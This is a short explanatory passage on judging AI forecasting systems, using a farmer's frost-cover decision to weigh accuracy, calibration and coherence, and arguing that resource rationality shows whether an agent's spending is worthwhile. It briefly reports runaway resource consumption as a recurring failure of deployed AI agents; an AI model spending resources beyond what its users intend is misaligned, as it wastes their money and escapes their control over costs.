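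People who rely on a system's forecasts should care mainly about accuracy and calibration. If the farmer trusted the overconfident forecaster, he or she would pay €80 to cover the crop, when leaving it uncovered would cost only €30 on average. Incoherence matters less, but it can still lead two people who read different answers to make opposite decisions. If covering the crop cost €32, a farmer who used the sloppy forecaster's 0.30 for frost would leave it uncovered, while a neighbour who subtracted its 0.65 for no frost from 1 would get 0.35 and cover it. If the system also chooses which data to collect, the verifier should test action coherence as well, since inconsistent updating can lead the system to choose data poorly.

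A developer who wants to limit costs has reason to choose resource rationality. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of deployed AI agents. A fixed spending limit could prevent the worst cases without any theory of rationality, but it wouldn't show whether the spending below it was worthwhile. At the user's price of €1 per 0.01 on the Brier scale, the expensive forecaster's extra computation is worth at most €0.25, so the forecaster could stay within a limit of €1 a night and still waste most of that money.
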